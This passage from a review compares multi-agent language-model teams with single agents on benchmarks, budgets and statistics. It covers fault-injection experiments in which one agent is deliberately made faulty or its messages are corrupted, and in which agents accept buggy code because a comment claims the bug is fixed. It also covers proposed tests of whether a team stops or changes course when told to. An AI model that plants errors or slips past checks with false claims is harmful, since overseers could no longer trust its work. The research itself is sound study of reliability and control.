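Programming allows a stricter test, because software can check the result. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) starts with 34 real changes to 12 open-source libraries and adds further features that somebody might plausibly want at the same time. The features for one version of a library form a pool, and every pair of features in a pool makes one task. A pool of six features therefore gives 15 tasks, and all the pools together give 652. For each pool, the researchers wrote a single solution that contains every feature and passes every test, which shows that the two features in any pair can work together.

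Two agents each receive one feature to add and their own copy of the program. Each agent sees only its own assignment but can message the other at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features on the merged program. A small language model resolves trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation, so that these do not count as failures of cooperation. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

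Pairs of agents built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25 per cent of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that implemented both features. No coordinator directed the pairs, so this result concerns cooperation between equals. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30.0 per cent with four.

The difficulty of the features doesn't fully explain the agents' failures. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues looked at pairs in which each agent could implement its own feature alone, and the best models still failed about half of these. Dividing the work doesn't in itself make the tasks unmanageable, since pairs of human developers under the same restrictions solved nine out of ten tasks, while the agents solved three.

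The messages significantly reduced conflicts between the two sets of changes in most models, but they did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed which values their code should use. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of pairs whose first message contained a plan, compared with 51.5 per cent of other pairs, though pairs that plan early may differ in other ways.

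Khatua and colleagues add a measure called retention, because a fall of 20 percentage points is a larger proportional loss for a model that starts with a lower success rate. A model that falls from 50 to 30 per cent loses 40 per cent of its successes, while one that falls from 80 to 60 per cent loses 25 per cent. The researchers sort the tasks into ten levels of difficulty, plot success at each level for the single agent and for the pair, and divide the area under the pair's curve by the area under the single agent's. A retention of 0.64 means that the pair achieves 64 per cent of the single agent's performance.

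An unreviewed report on the benchmark's website, CooperBench (2026), gives results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, and adds a team with a lead.

| Arrangement | Pairs solved | Success rate | Median time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| One agent with both features | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two equals who can exchange code | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| A lead and a worker with a task list and shared notes | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

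The lead implements one feature, merges the worker's code into its own and reruns the tests. The team with a lead is the slowest of the three because the lead typically keeps working for more than two minutes after the worker has finished. (The single agent ran on busier machines, so its true time is somewhat shorter than the table shows.) Most of the team's failures also arose during merging. In 87 per cent of the team's failures, the combined program was too broken for the tests to start.

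The team's rate is almost six percentage points higher than the single agent's, but it is based on 16 fewer pairs. If those pairs count as failures, the advantage shrinks to about four points. The run recorded no token counts or costs, so nobody can calculate the overhead or say whether a single agent with the same budget would have done as well.

Agents working as equals did much better here than in the original experiment, where they succeeded half as often as a single agent. The newer run changed the model, the agents' software and their access to each other's code, and any of these changes may explain the improvement. The shared notes seem to matter a great deal for the team with a lead. In a test on about 50 pairs, removing the notes lowered that team's success rate from 62 to 33 per cent.

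### When the scoring rule decides the winner

*TeamBench* (2026) assigns planning, execution and checking to separate agents and enforces the separation through their permissions. In its results, teams do better than a single agent where the single agent struggles, but worse where it already does well. In 40 sessions with people under the same division of roles, those who worked with agents often began approving quickly, which was not visible in the success rate.

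*Global Coherence* (2026) reanalyses 164 combinations of model and task from the benchmark's published runs. Under the default rule, the full team passed 35.4 per cent and a single agent with all the same information passed 15.9 per cent. Most of the gap arose because a run could pass only with the checker's written approval, which single agents often never wrote. If runs missing only this approval count as passes, as they do in the benchmark's public ranking, the figures are 36.0 and 31.1 per cent. A gap that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time if the two were equally good.

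The result also depends on which single agent the team is compared with. The team scored 13.4 points higher than an agent that had not received the specification, but that comparison mostly measures the value of reading the specification. Removing the planner or the checker lowered the team's pass rate by 11 to 14 points. The smaller team also uses less computation, so the missing role may not explain the whole drop.

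### Language models as judges

Tests can check a program, but they cannot grade a research proposal or decide whether a message was helpful, so benchmarks often use a language model for these judgments. Khatua and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 to sort failed runs by their symptoms, while people identified the underlying causes in 50 of them.

A judge model may share the agents' misunderstandings, just as a reviewer in the team may, or it may be unable to tell good work from bad. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), an unreviewed series of small experiments, ran a team twice on each of ten tasks and had a model choose the better result without seeing the hidden tests. Doubling the computation left the score at five tasks out of ten, because the judge's choices gained one task that the team had previously failed and lost one that it had previously solved.

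Evaluators can compare a judge with people, or with a second judge, and report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. If two raters each accept 90 per cent of runs, they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91 per cent, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.5. Kim and colleagues report high kappas, from 0.87 to 0.91, for the checks that count factual errors in four of their benchmarks, although raters who agree can still both be wrong.

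### How many tasks are enough

Runs of agent teams are expensive, and many comparisons use few tasks. Kim and colleagues used 20 tasks for each configuration on two of their six benchmarks. If the single agent in the worked example solves 10 of 20 tasks and the team solves 12, the 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 30 to 70 per cent for the agent and from 39 to 78 per cent for the team, so either could be better. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50 and 60 per cent, an evaluator would need to test each on nearly 400 separate tasks.

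The experiments in *CooperAgents* show that results from a small sample can easily mislead. Two changes to the team's software, tested together, raised the number of tasks it solved from 5 to 6 out of 10. When the experimenters increased the number of tasks to 20, the changed team solved 8 and the original team solved 10.

Giving both systems the same tasks makes better use of a small sample, because the evaluator can count the tasks on which their results differ. For example, the agent might solve 50 of 100 tasks and the team 60. If the team solved all 50 of the agent's tasks and ten more, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). If the team solved 30 tasks that the agent failed but failed 20 that the agent solved, the difference could quite plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.2), and a builder would want to know why the team failed those 20.

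*CooperAgents* counts such losses directly, as features that a single agent gets right and the team breaks. Across 28 pairs of features, a team whose agents worked one after the other had no such losses, while a team that split the work and merged it afterwards had seven.

Similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. Khatua and colleagues drew their 652 feature pairs from only 199 features. In a pool of twelve features, each one appears in eleven pairs, and an agent that cannot implement it fails all eleven.

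### Tests of redirecting and stopping

The benchmarks from Zhu and colleagues and from Khatua and colleagues score the work that agents finish by themselves. No person changes the goal halfway through a run or orders the team to stop, so a high success rate is not evidence of controllability. Builders who care about controllability have to design a separate test for it.

A test of redirection could use the official's late switch from all-day to rush-hour traffic. The evaluator would measure how long the new instruction takes to reach every worker, how much usable work the team discards, and how many all-day figures remain in the briefing. A team could score well on the original request but badly on all three measures, for example because the coordinator gives the new instruction only to workers it starts afterwards.

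To test how well a team stops when told to, the evaluator would order it to stop at random moments and count the actions that take effect afterwards. If three workers each send an e-mail every ten seconds and the order takes forty seconds to reach them, they send twelve more e-mails. Measuring the average delay is not enough, because a single slow worker with permission to delete files could do most of the damage.

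### Testing in stages

No benchmark reproduces the conditions in which a particular organisation will use its team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore recommend testing in stages, from simulation to deployment, so that the harm a failure could do increases gradually. Their advice is for organisations that control all the agents in a system.

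They argue that testing each agent separately is not enough because some failures arise only when agents interact. They describe agents built on similar models that all fail on the same input, and agents that reinforce each other's errors until they reach a false consensus. An agent can also make wrong assumptions about what information other agents have. In one of their examples, an agent that processes new employees has to work with others that grant computer access and set up the payroll. Each agent might pass its own tests, but a new employee could still start work on the payroll without computer access.

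Reid and colleagues judge the validity of every test by whether it measures what it is supposed to, gives consistent results and matches real use. Since no single method does well on all three, they combine several. Simulations are safe but artificial. Records of real operation are more realistic, but they are available only once the system is running. The organisation can also compare the team with a baseline and use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. A finding is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses point to the same problem.

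The bus team might start with invented requests and a simulated web in which the evaluator has planted misleading studies. It could then answer old requests for which the town already has a good briefing. After that it might take live requests, with an official checking every source before anyone uses the result, and later checking only a sample. Reid and colleagues leave the organisation to decide at each stage whether the failures it has seen are acceptable, because that depends on what the team is for.

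The number of requests at each stage limits what the organisation can conclude. If a team handles 100 requests without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A town that then sent it 10,000 requests might see as many as 300 serious failures. If the team had handled 1,000 requests without one, the upper limit would be 0.3 per cent, or 30 failures in 10,000 requests. These limits assume that later requests resemble the earlier ones and that the team stays the same, so the count has to start again when the builder replaces the language model.

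## Controlled comparisons of teams and single agents

Kim and colleagues gave single agents and four kinds of team the same tasks, prompts and tools, so that any difference in success would come from how the agents worked together. A configuration in their study is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. The first version, from December 2025, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the five arrangements on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. A later version added two software benchmarks with eight models each, which brought the total to 260.

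The table compares single agents with centralised teams of one coordinator and three workers. The success rates are averages over the models.

| Benchmark | What the agents do | Tasks per configuration | One agent | Centralised team | Relative change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Finance Agent | Answer an analyst's questions about companies | 50 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over many web pages | 100 | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
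| Workbench | Do office work with e-mail, calendars and customer records | 100 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair reported faults in real software | 20 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administer a computer with typed commands | 20 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Make objects in the game Minecraft | 100 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The gain on Finance Agent was 28 percentage points and the loss on PlanCraft was 29. The relative changes differ much more because the single agent scored lower on Finance Agent than on PlanCraft.

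Kim and colleagues report an average change of −0.3 per cent across all four team designs, including those without a coordinator. For centralised teams alone, the six relative changes average +1.2 per cent, but these teams solved slightly fewer tasks on average than single agents, 44.0 per cent against 45.5. These averages are of little use to a builder because the result depends so heavily on the task.

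Most of the gain on Finance Agent does not require a coordinator. Independent workers, whose reports the software simply joined together, improved on the single agent's score by 57 per cent, solving about 55 per cent of the tasks. The coordinator can therefore account for only about 8 of the 28 points gained. Decentralised teams, which debate as equals, came within about two points of the centralised ones.

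The results for the two software benchmarks come from only 20 tasks each. The published averages cover nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, which is missing from the description of the experiment. Each arrangement therefore had 180 runs per benchmark, all on the same 20 tasks. On Terminal-Bench, centralised teams succeeded in 50 runs and single agents in 62. On SWE-bench Verified, centralised teams succeeded in 91 and single agents in 94.

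### Why splitting helps one task and harms another

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and crafting with traces from both. One PlanCraft task is to make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves six pieces of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigns the recipe to one worker, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes a single step, and every agent can already see the inventory, so only the worker who crafts the wall does anything necessary, while the others mainly produce messages.

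Longer crafting tasks are no easier to split, because each move changes the remaining materials. An agent must know the result of one move before it can choose the next.

In the finance trace, a single agent searches the news about a merger, then the companies' official filings, and spends five more turns following one lead after another without investigating the merger broadly enough. In the team, one worker covers regulation and news, another covers the filings, and a third covers the effects on the business. Each can finish its search without waiting for the others, and the coordinator combines what they find.

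This pattern fits the theory of planning, which suggests that teams do best when the parts of a task are independent. The parts of the briefing on free bus travel are only partly independent. Workers can search for traffic counts and passenger surveys separately, but somebody has to interpret the two together.

A task's difficulty is a much weaker predictor of whether it will split well. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1, and Finance Agent and PlanCraft scored almost the same (0.41 and 0.42). They nevertheless propose that coordination should do more harm than good above a score of about 0.40, though Finance Agent, which is just above that threshold, gained the most. The score is also partly circular, because one of its three components is how much teams lost on the benchmark.

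### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues write in one passage that they gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations, and in another that they matched total reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per task. Other figures in the paper fit neither description. An appendix gives the single agent's limit as 10 iterations. A centralised team is allowed five rounds, and each of its three workers may take three iterations per round, so the workers alone may take up to 45.

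Single agents took 7.2 turns per task on average and centralised teams took 27.7. The published overheads are the extra turns relative to single agents, and were 58 per cent for independent workers, 263 per cent for decentralised teams, 285 per cent for centralised teams and 515 per cent for hybrid teams. Centralised teams also seem to have used about three times as many tokens as single agents, because single agents had 3.1 times as many successes per token at nearly the same success rate.

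If the teams did have more computation, their loss on PlanCraft is more convincing, since they lost despite that advantage, but their gain on Finance Agent is less so. A single agent with 45 iterations might have investigated the merger as broadly as three workers did, and the paper reports no such run.

Larger teams take disproportionately more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents. It predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten, but these are extrapolations, because they fitted the curve to averages for teams of at most four. The number of turns also depended on how the team was arranged, ranging from 11.4 to 26.1 for teams of three. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while centralised teams built on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond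 five.

### Whether a coordinator contains errors

One argument for a coordinator is that it catches its workers' mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grow by a factor of 17.2 among independent workers but only 4.4 in centralised teams. Both figures are trace-level estimates of extra work.

The difference in wrong results is far smaller. The success rates in the same table imply that independent workers failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams 1.01 times as often. The paper reports task-level ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. When the researchers fitted a statistical model to all 260 results, error amplification did not significantly predict success (p = 0.66). It did so only in combination with the single agent's success rate, and that effect is no longer significant after correcting for the number of effects they tested.

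A coordinator may still reduce some kinds of mistake. Agents in centralised teams left out something they had already established at a rate of 8.3 per cent, compared with a baseline of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent. Contradictions were also rarer. But the teams did not solve more tasks overall, so either these mistakes seldom decided the outcome or the teams made other mistakes instead.

### A formula for choosing an arrangement

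Kim and colleagues also propose using their statistical model to choose between a single agent and a team. It has 20 parameters and predicts the success rate from the language model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. To test it, they repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the configurations and predicted the success rates of the rest.

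The predictions accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A model with only four parameters, which uses general ability, tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360. The difference of 0.013 is much smaller than the standard deviation between test rounds, which was 0.170.

Another way to compare the models is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. According to the caption of the paper's comparison, the full model has the best AIC, but its value of −236.3 is the worst of the four. The four-parameter model has −238.8, and a ten-parameter model that adds the coordination measures but not their interactions has the best value, −243.2.

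The full model also cannot show which aspect of coordination matters. The researchers give each arrangement one value for each measure, such as overhead or message density, and use that value for every benchmark. With only five arrangements, the data cannot separate the effects of five such measures.

More impressively, the model picked the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the configurations it had not seen, compared with 20 per cent for random choice and 54 per cent for a model based only on general ability. However, the unseen configurations came from the same six benchmarks. It is easy to predict that a language model will fail as a team at crafting after several others have failed, but an organisation with a new kind of task has no such results to draw on.

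### The threshold at 45 per cent

The study's best-known recommendation is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45 per cent of the tasks. The figure comes from two terms in the statistical model: the effect of more agents (0.040) and the change in that effect as the single agent gets better (−0.236). They cancel out when the single agent's success rate is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to about 45 per cent.

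The first of these numbers has a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero or negative, and the threshold could be noticeably higher or lower. The second number's p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105 when the calculation allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark, and to 0.084 after correction for multiple tests.

Kim and colleagues call the saturation effect their most robust finding because one term, the single agent's success rate by itself, passes both checks. Its effect is positive, which shows that teams tend to do well where single agents do well, but not whether extra agents help.

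They also report that the threshold correctly predicted 94 per cent of the results on the two software benchmarks. The published success rates give this figure (15 cases out of 16) if the single agent is compared each time with the best of the four team designs. This comparison makes gains below the threshold easy to find, because even if all five arrangements were equally good, the best of the four teams would beat the single agent by luck in nearly four cases out of five.

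A fairer comparison uses only centralised teams and single agents, and it supports half of the rule. Including Gemini 3 Flash, there are 18 cases. In the nine where the single agent solved at least 45 per cent of tasks, the centralised team always did worse. In the other nine, the team did better in five, worse in two and equally well in two. Some of the losses may not be real, because a single agent that scored high on 20 tasks was probably a little lucky and would tend to score lower if tested again.

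The other benchmarks fit the rule less well. On BrowseComp-Plus, where single agents solved 32 per cent of tasks, centralised teams did no better. On Workbench, where single agents solved 63 per cent, decentralised teams did 5.6 per cent better, and the paper recommends such a team for that kind of task. A builder can reasonably take a high single-agent success rate as a warning against using a team, but a low rate does not mean a coordinator will help.

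### What newer models may change

Better models could make coordinators less useful, because a strong single agent leaves less room for improvement. But coordinators running on better models might also write clearer assignments and extract more information from the workers' reports, which would make them more useful. Kim and colleagues tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | One agent | Centralised team | Hybrid team | Model's prediction for the hybrid team |
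| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 44% | 44% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% | 56% |

The formula predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three models, and was wrong each time. Centralised teams beat the single agent with every model, on a benchmark where the older models had gained nothing on average. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 under a new title, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. The results for the two Gemini models show that a more capable model does not always outgrow those benefits.

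The team also did better in the newer CooperBench run with GPT-5.5, where a lead and a worker solved slightly more pairs of features than one agent. But the team and the single agent used different numbers of tokens in both experiments, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

In three tests by Kim and colleagues, teams that combined a strong and a weaker model did slightly better when the workers, rather than the coordinator, used the strong one. A team with GPT-5 as coordinator and the much weaker GPT-5 nano as workers scored 19 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus, while the reverse arrangement scored 21 per cent. The same swap raised the score from 37 to 42 per cent with two Claude models and from 18 to 23 per cent with two Gemini models. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance.

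### Giving both sides the same thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, fixed the budget more strictly by limiting the number of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working out an answer. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table gives average accuracy for a single agent and three of their five team designs.

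| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Planner with workers in sequence | Planner with workers in parallel | Debate |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

Teams led only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With 1,000, the planner with parallel workers, the design closest to a centralised team, was almost five points behind the single agent. With 10,000, it was 2.7 points behind, although debate nearly matched the single agent. A team was ahead in some individual tests. On the harder questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the single agent scored 41.9, or 45.5 when told to analyse the question at greater length.

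Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent can read and M is a set of messages written from C, then I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). This means the messages cannot contain more information about the answer than C does. An ideal single agent could write the same messages for itself and then answer as the team would, so it could never do worse than the team.

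Real models do not make ideal use of what they read, and the theorem allows teams to do better when a single agent gets confused. To test this, the researchers replaced part of the text with random words. The single agent was ahead when they replaced 30 per cent, but the planner with sequential workers was clearly ahead at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead. In this test at least, a long context full of distractions was not enough to make a team worthwhile.

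An analysis of individual answers found that the single agent and the team failed in different ways. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a limit of 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things, which sometimes led it to an answer the single agent never considered. At other times it drifted from the question or lost a correct answer while merging.

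This budget was only a maximum, and the single agent and the team did not use it equally. With Gemini, the single agent showed only about 260 tokens of reasoning per question and the team showed about 530, so the team lost despite writing more. The agents also had no tools, so the experiment did not test what happens when workers search for new information, which is where Kim and colleagues found their largest gain.

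### Voting as a cheaper alternative

A single model can also use a larger budget to answer several times and take the most common answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, shows how much this comparison matters with results from Choi, Zhu and Li, who tested debates between five agents. One answer from one agent was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote among five separate answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also takes less computation, because the debate starts with the same five answers and then adds more rounds.

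Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied the same test to nine published studies. Of 123 team results that beat a single answer, 53 lost their lead when the single model could answer several times. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several answers or a matched budget, and beat them in about a quarter of the comparisons. On Kim and colleagues' two software benchmarks, he counts centralised teams ahead in 5 of 18 cases.

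The average is weak evidence of how often teams help in general, because Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not select the studies through a systematic search and six of the nine were designed to question the benefits of teams. Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Five briefings on bus fares, for example, would all differ, so somebody would have to read them to choose one.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) tested a team in which a planner set goals, an executor acted and a critic corrected the executor when it got stuck. All three used the same small model. A program improved the instructions for the team and for a single agent, using the same total number of model calls for each. On 134 household tasks in a text-based world, the team solved 103 and the single agent 101, but the team used 1.8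 times as many calls per task in the final test.

The program wrote useful instructions for the executor but left those of the planner and critic empty. With two to three times as much computation for the improvement stage, the team only matched the single agent. On a shopping benchmark, the team scored lower than the single agent, though the difference could be due to chance. A planner that runs on the same small model as the executor and has the same information may have nothing to add. The experiment does not show whether a more capable model would make better use of the planner role.

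### Where teams win on an equal budget

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about voting. In its tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting with comparable computation. A mixture of agents, in which further models read and combine the first models' answers, scored 2.7 points higher.

The mixture may lead because it uses different models, which make different mistakes. On the same benchmark, a mixture that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built from copies of one small model scored 7.2 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens. If diversity is the reason, a builder might get part of the benefit by having different models vote without communicating.

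*WybeCoder* (2026) describes a stronger case for dividing the work. Its agents write programs and prove them correct, and the team splits each proof into smaller goals. Continuing one attempt was a better use of computation than starting a second for up to about 22 model calls when agents worked in sequence, and for up to about 1,200 when the team split goals.

Proofs suit this approach because software can check each part, so the team can keep what is correct and work on the rest. The official's briefing has no such check, so an early mistake may go uncorrected through every later round. The figures measure how well each system uses additional computation, not which solves more problems with a given number of calls.

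### When each agent knows something different

In most of these tests, every agent receives the full question. Workers in a real team often have different information, like the worker who read the footnote about parking and the one who found the survey of bus passengers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built an artificial task in which information is divided in this way. Five agents choose one of four candidates. All five see four criteria that favour a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six other criteria that favour the right one.

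The agents chose correctly 18.2 per cent of the time after a debate, and 7.7 per cent of the time when five of them voted without talking. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. A single agent with all the criteria was right 92.5 per cent of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. In just 6 per cent of the tasks, every agent mentioned both of the further criteria it had seen.

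The lead over voting may not come from the information in the messages. When the experimenter replaced them with messages from other tasks, the agents were right 24.8 per cent of the time. The model was small and the task artificial, so stronger agents may share far more. The result still suggests giving one agent all the information, if it fits into one context window, before trying to make several agents exchange it.

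### How the choice of budget can reverse a result

Researchers comparing a team with a single agent have to decide what to hold equal, and their choice affects which one the comparison favours. In an invented example, a single agent solves 50 per cent of its tasks in one attempt and a team solves 60 per cent. The team makes more calls, but each worker reads a short history, and the workers run at the same time on a cheaper model.

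| What both sides get equally | One attempt by the single agent | One run of the team | Attempts the single agent can complete | Who does better |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Model calls | 20 | 60 | 3 | One agent, with up to 87.5% |
| Tokens | 100,000 | 120,000 | 1 | Team |
| Money | $1.00 | $0.50 | 0 | Team |
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 | Team |

As in the earlier example, the 87.5 per cent figure holds only if the attempts are independent and someone can recognise a correct result. If the single agent fails the same tasks every time, the team wins all four comparisons. If both used the same model at the same price, the team would cost $1.20, and the single agent could complete one attempt for that amount.

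The comparison also depends on what the limit counts. Tran and Kiela count only thinking tokens, which leaves out the messages that workers read. A limit on all tokens would therefore be harder on the team. A limit on the number of calls ignores how much the agent reads in each call, so it favours a single agent whose calls get longer over a team whose workers keep short histories.

To avoid some of these disputes, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes different standards for claiming and denying a benefit. Researchers who claim that a team is better should compare it with a single agent that has at least as much of the resource in question. Those who claim it is no better should show a single agent that does as well with the same amount or less. By this standard, the gain on Finance Agent remains unproven until the team beats a single agent that has at least as many turns.

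None of these experiments gives the team and the single agent the same amount of time, although speed is one of the main reasons to run workers in parallel. An official who needs the briefing for a council meeting at noon would want to know what each system can deliver by then, and might pay for three times as many tokens. A fair comparison would set the team against several single agents, each working on the whole briefing at the same time, with enough time left for somebody to pick the best version.

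## Experiments with errors, faulty workers and reviewers

To test whether a coordinator limits the effects of its workers' mistakes, researchers can plant mistakes in a team and compare its results with those of the same team without the planted mistakes. Ordinary runs rarely show whether the coordinator does this, because nobody knows how many mistakes the workers made.

### Planting errors in one agent

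*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces errors in two ways. In one, a language model rewrites an agent's instructions so that the agent still does its job but makes mistakes that are hard to notice. In the other, software intercepts the agent's messages and replaces a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The second method gives better control over the errors, because an agent told to make mistakes sometimes makes none.

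The researchers tested six existing systems on four tasks: writing short programs, solving arithmetic puzzles, translating, and judging which of two texts is better. Each system had one faulty agent, and the other agents were not told about it.

| Structure | Systems | Faulty agent | Average fall in performance |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | The programmer | 23.7% |
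| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | Camel, SPP | The assistant or programmer | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical: a higher agent directs or judges the others | MAD, AgentVerse | A debater or solver | 5.5% |

The hierarchical teams did best with both methods and both models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The size of their advantage is less certain, because Huang and colleagues report in their conclusion that these teams lost 12.1 and 9.2 per cent with the two methods, and those figures cannot average 5.5 per cent.

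Huang and colleagues suggest that hierarchical teams recover because the higher agent sees several versions of the same answer. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides, so the judge still hears from one debater who isn't faulty. In the linear systems, the faulty agent was the only programmer. The experiment may therefore be better evidence for second opinions than for hierarchy. In the bus example, the coordinator gives each worker a different part of the briefing, so it has nothing to compare with the first worker's report.

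The choice of tasks may also have helped the hierarchical teams. Both performed all four tasks, while one linear and one flat system only wrote programs. The faults reduced performance most in programming, by an average of 22.6 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in translation.

Obvious errors did less harm than subtle ones, and occasionally helped. In one run, a planted error led another agent to ask for a correction, and the rewrite removed an older error that nobody had noticed. Logic errors did more damage than syntax errors. The agents also trusted claims about the code more than the code itself. All six systems could accept a faulty program if it contained a comment that the bug had been fixed.

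### Adding a reviewer

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on Self-collaboration, a linear team of three agents. In one, they added an inspector, an agent that reads every message and corrects it. In the other, they told every agent to challenge the messages it receives. The table shows the share of programming problems the team solved.

| Fault | No remedy | Inspector | Instruction to challenge | Both |
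| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 76.2% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 74.4% | 70.7% | 75.0% |
| Errors planted in messages | 40.9% | 67.7% | 72.0% | 73.8% |

The two remedies together recovered more than nine tenths of the loss. This suggests that the linear teams were weak partly because nobody checked the work properly. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), in its review of earlier research, also criticises tests of linear teams for often including no later step to correct errors.

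The instruction to challenge did better than the inspector when the errors were in the messages, and it requires no additional agent. The inspector made almost no difference to the team without planted faults, although it had to read everything. The planted faults affected every message from one agent, which is probably far more than an ordinary worker gets wrong. To know whether a reviewer is worth its cost, a builder would need to measure how often the workers actually fail.

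### Lost messages and newer models

Newer experiments use different models and test different kinds of fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of over 29,000 runs that left the agents unchanged but dropped, delayed or damaged messages between them. Flat teams succeeded in 53.0 per cent of the runs with faults, sequential teams in 3.3 per cent and hierarchical teams in 3.2 per cent.

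Almost all of the difference came from faults in messages that pass evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. When such a message never arrived, the flat team's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than either other team's. When the fault affected a request for action or a tool's result, the three teams' success rates differed by less than one percentage point.

Although this seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who ranked the hierarchical teams first, teams in both experiments recovered when the agent that needed the right information had a second way to get it, a protection that a hierarchy with only one route lacks. The judge in MAD heard another debater, and the checker in the flat team could get the evidence another way.

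Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7 per cent of failures were silent, meaning that nothing signalled them at the time. The share rose to 76.2 per cent when part of a message's content was missing. Losing the footnote about parking charges would be a failure of this kind, because the summary still looks complete without it. Changing the language model fixed at most 4.5 per cent of the failed cases, while changing to a flat team fixed between 19 and 27 per cent.

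Redundancy also helped in *ResMAS* (2026), where agents failed at random and resilience rose with the number of agents and links. In a pilot experiment with school arithmetic, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that teams could still reach a consensus when six out of seven agents were faulty. A classical theorem allows only two faulty members in a group of seven, because fewer than a third may be faulty, but it applies to programs that follow a fixed procedure for agreeing. Agents can also check the arithmetic to tell which agent is right, though this ability helps less when nobody in the team can check a claim.

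### Predicting how far an error spreads

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to use the behaviour of single agents to predict how errors spread. They tested three Qwen models, two of them from the 3.5 generation, in six arrangements, including voting and a hierarchy. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with a planted error. Another language model scored how much the content of each agent's input and output had changed.

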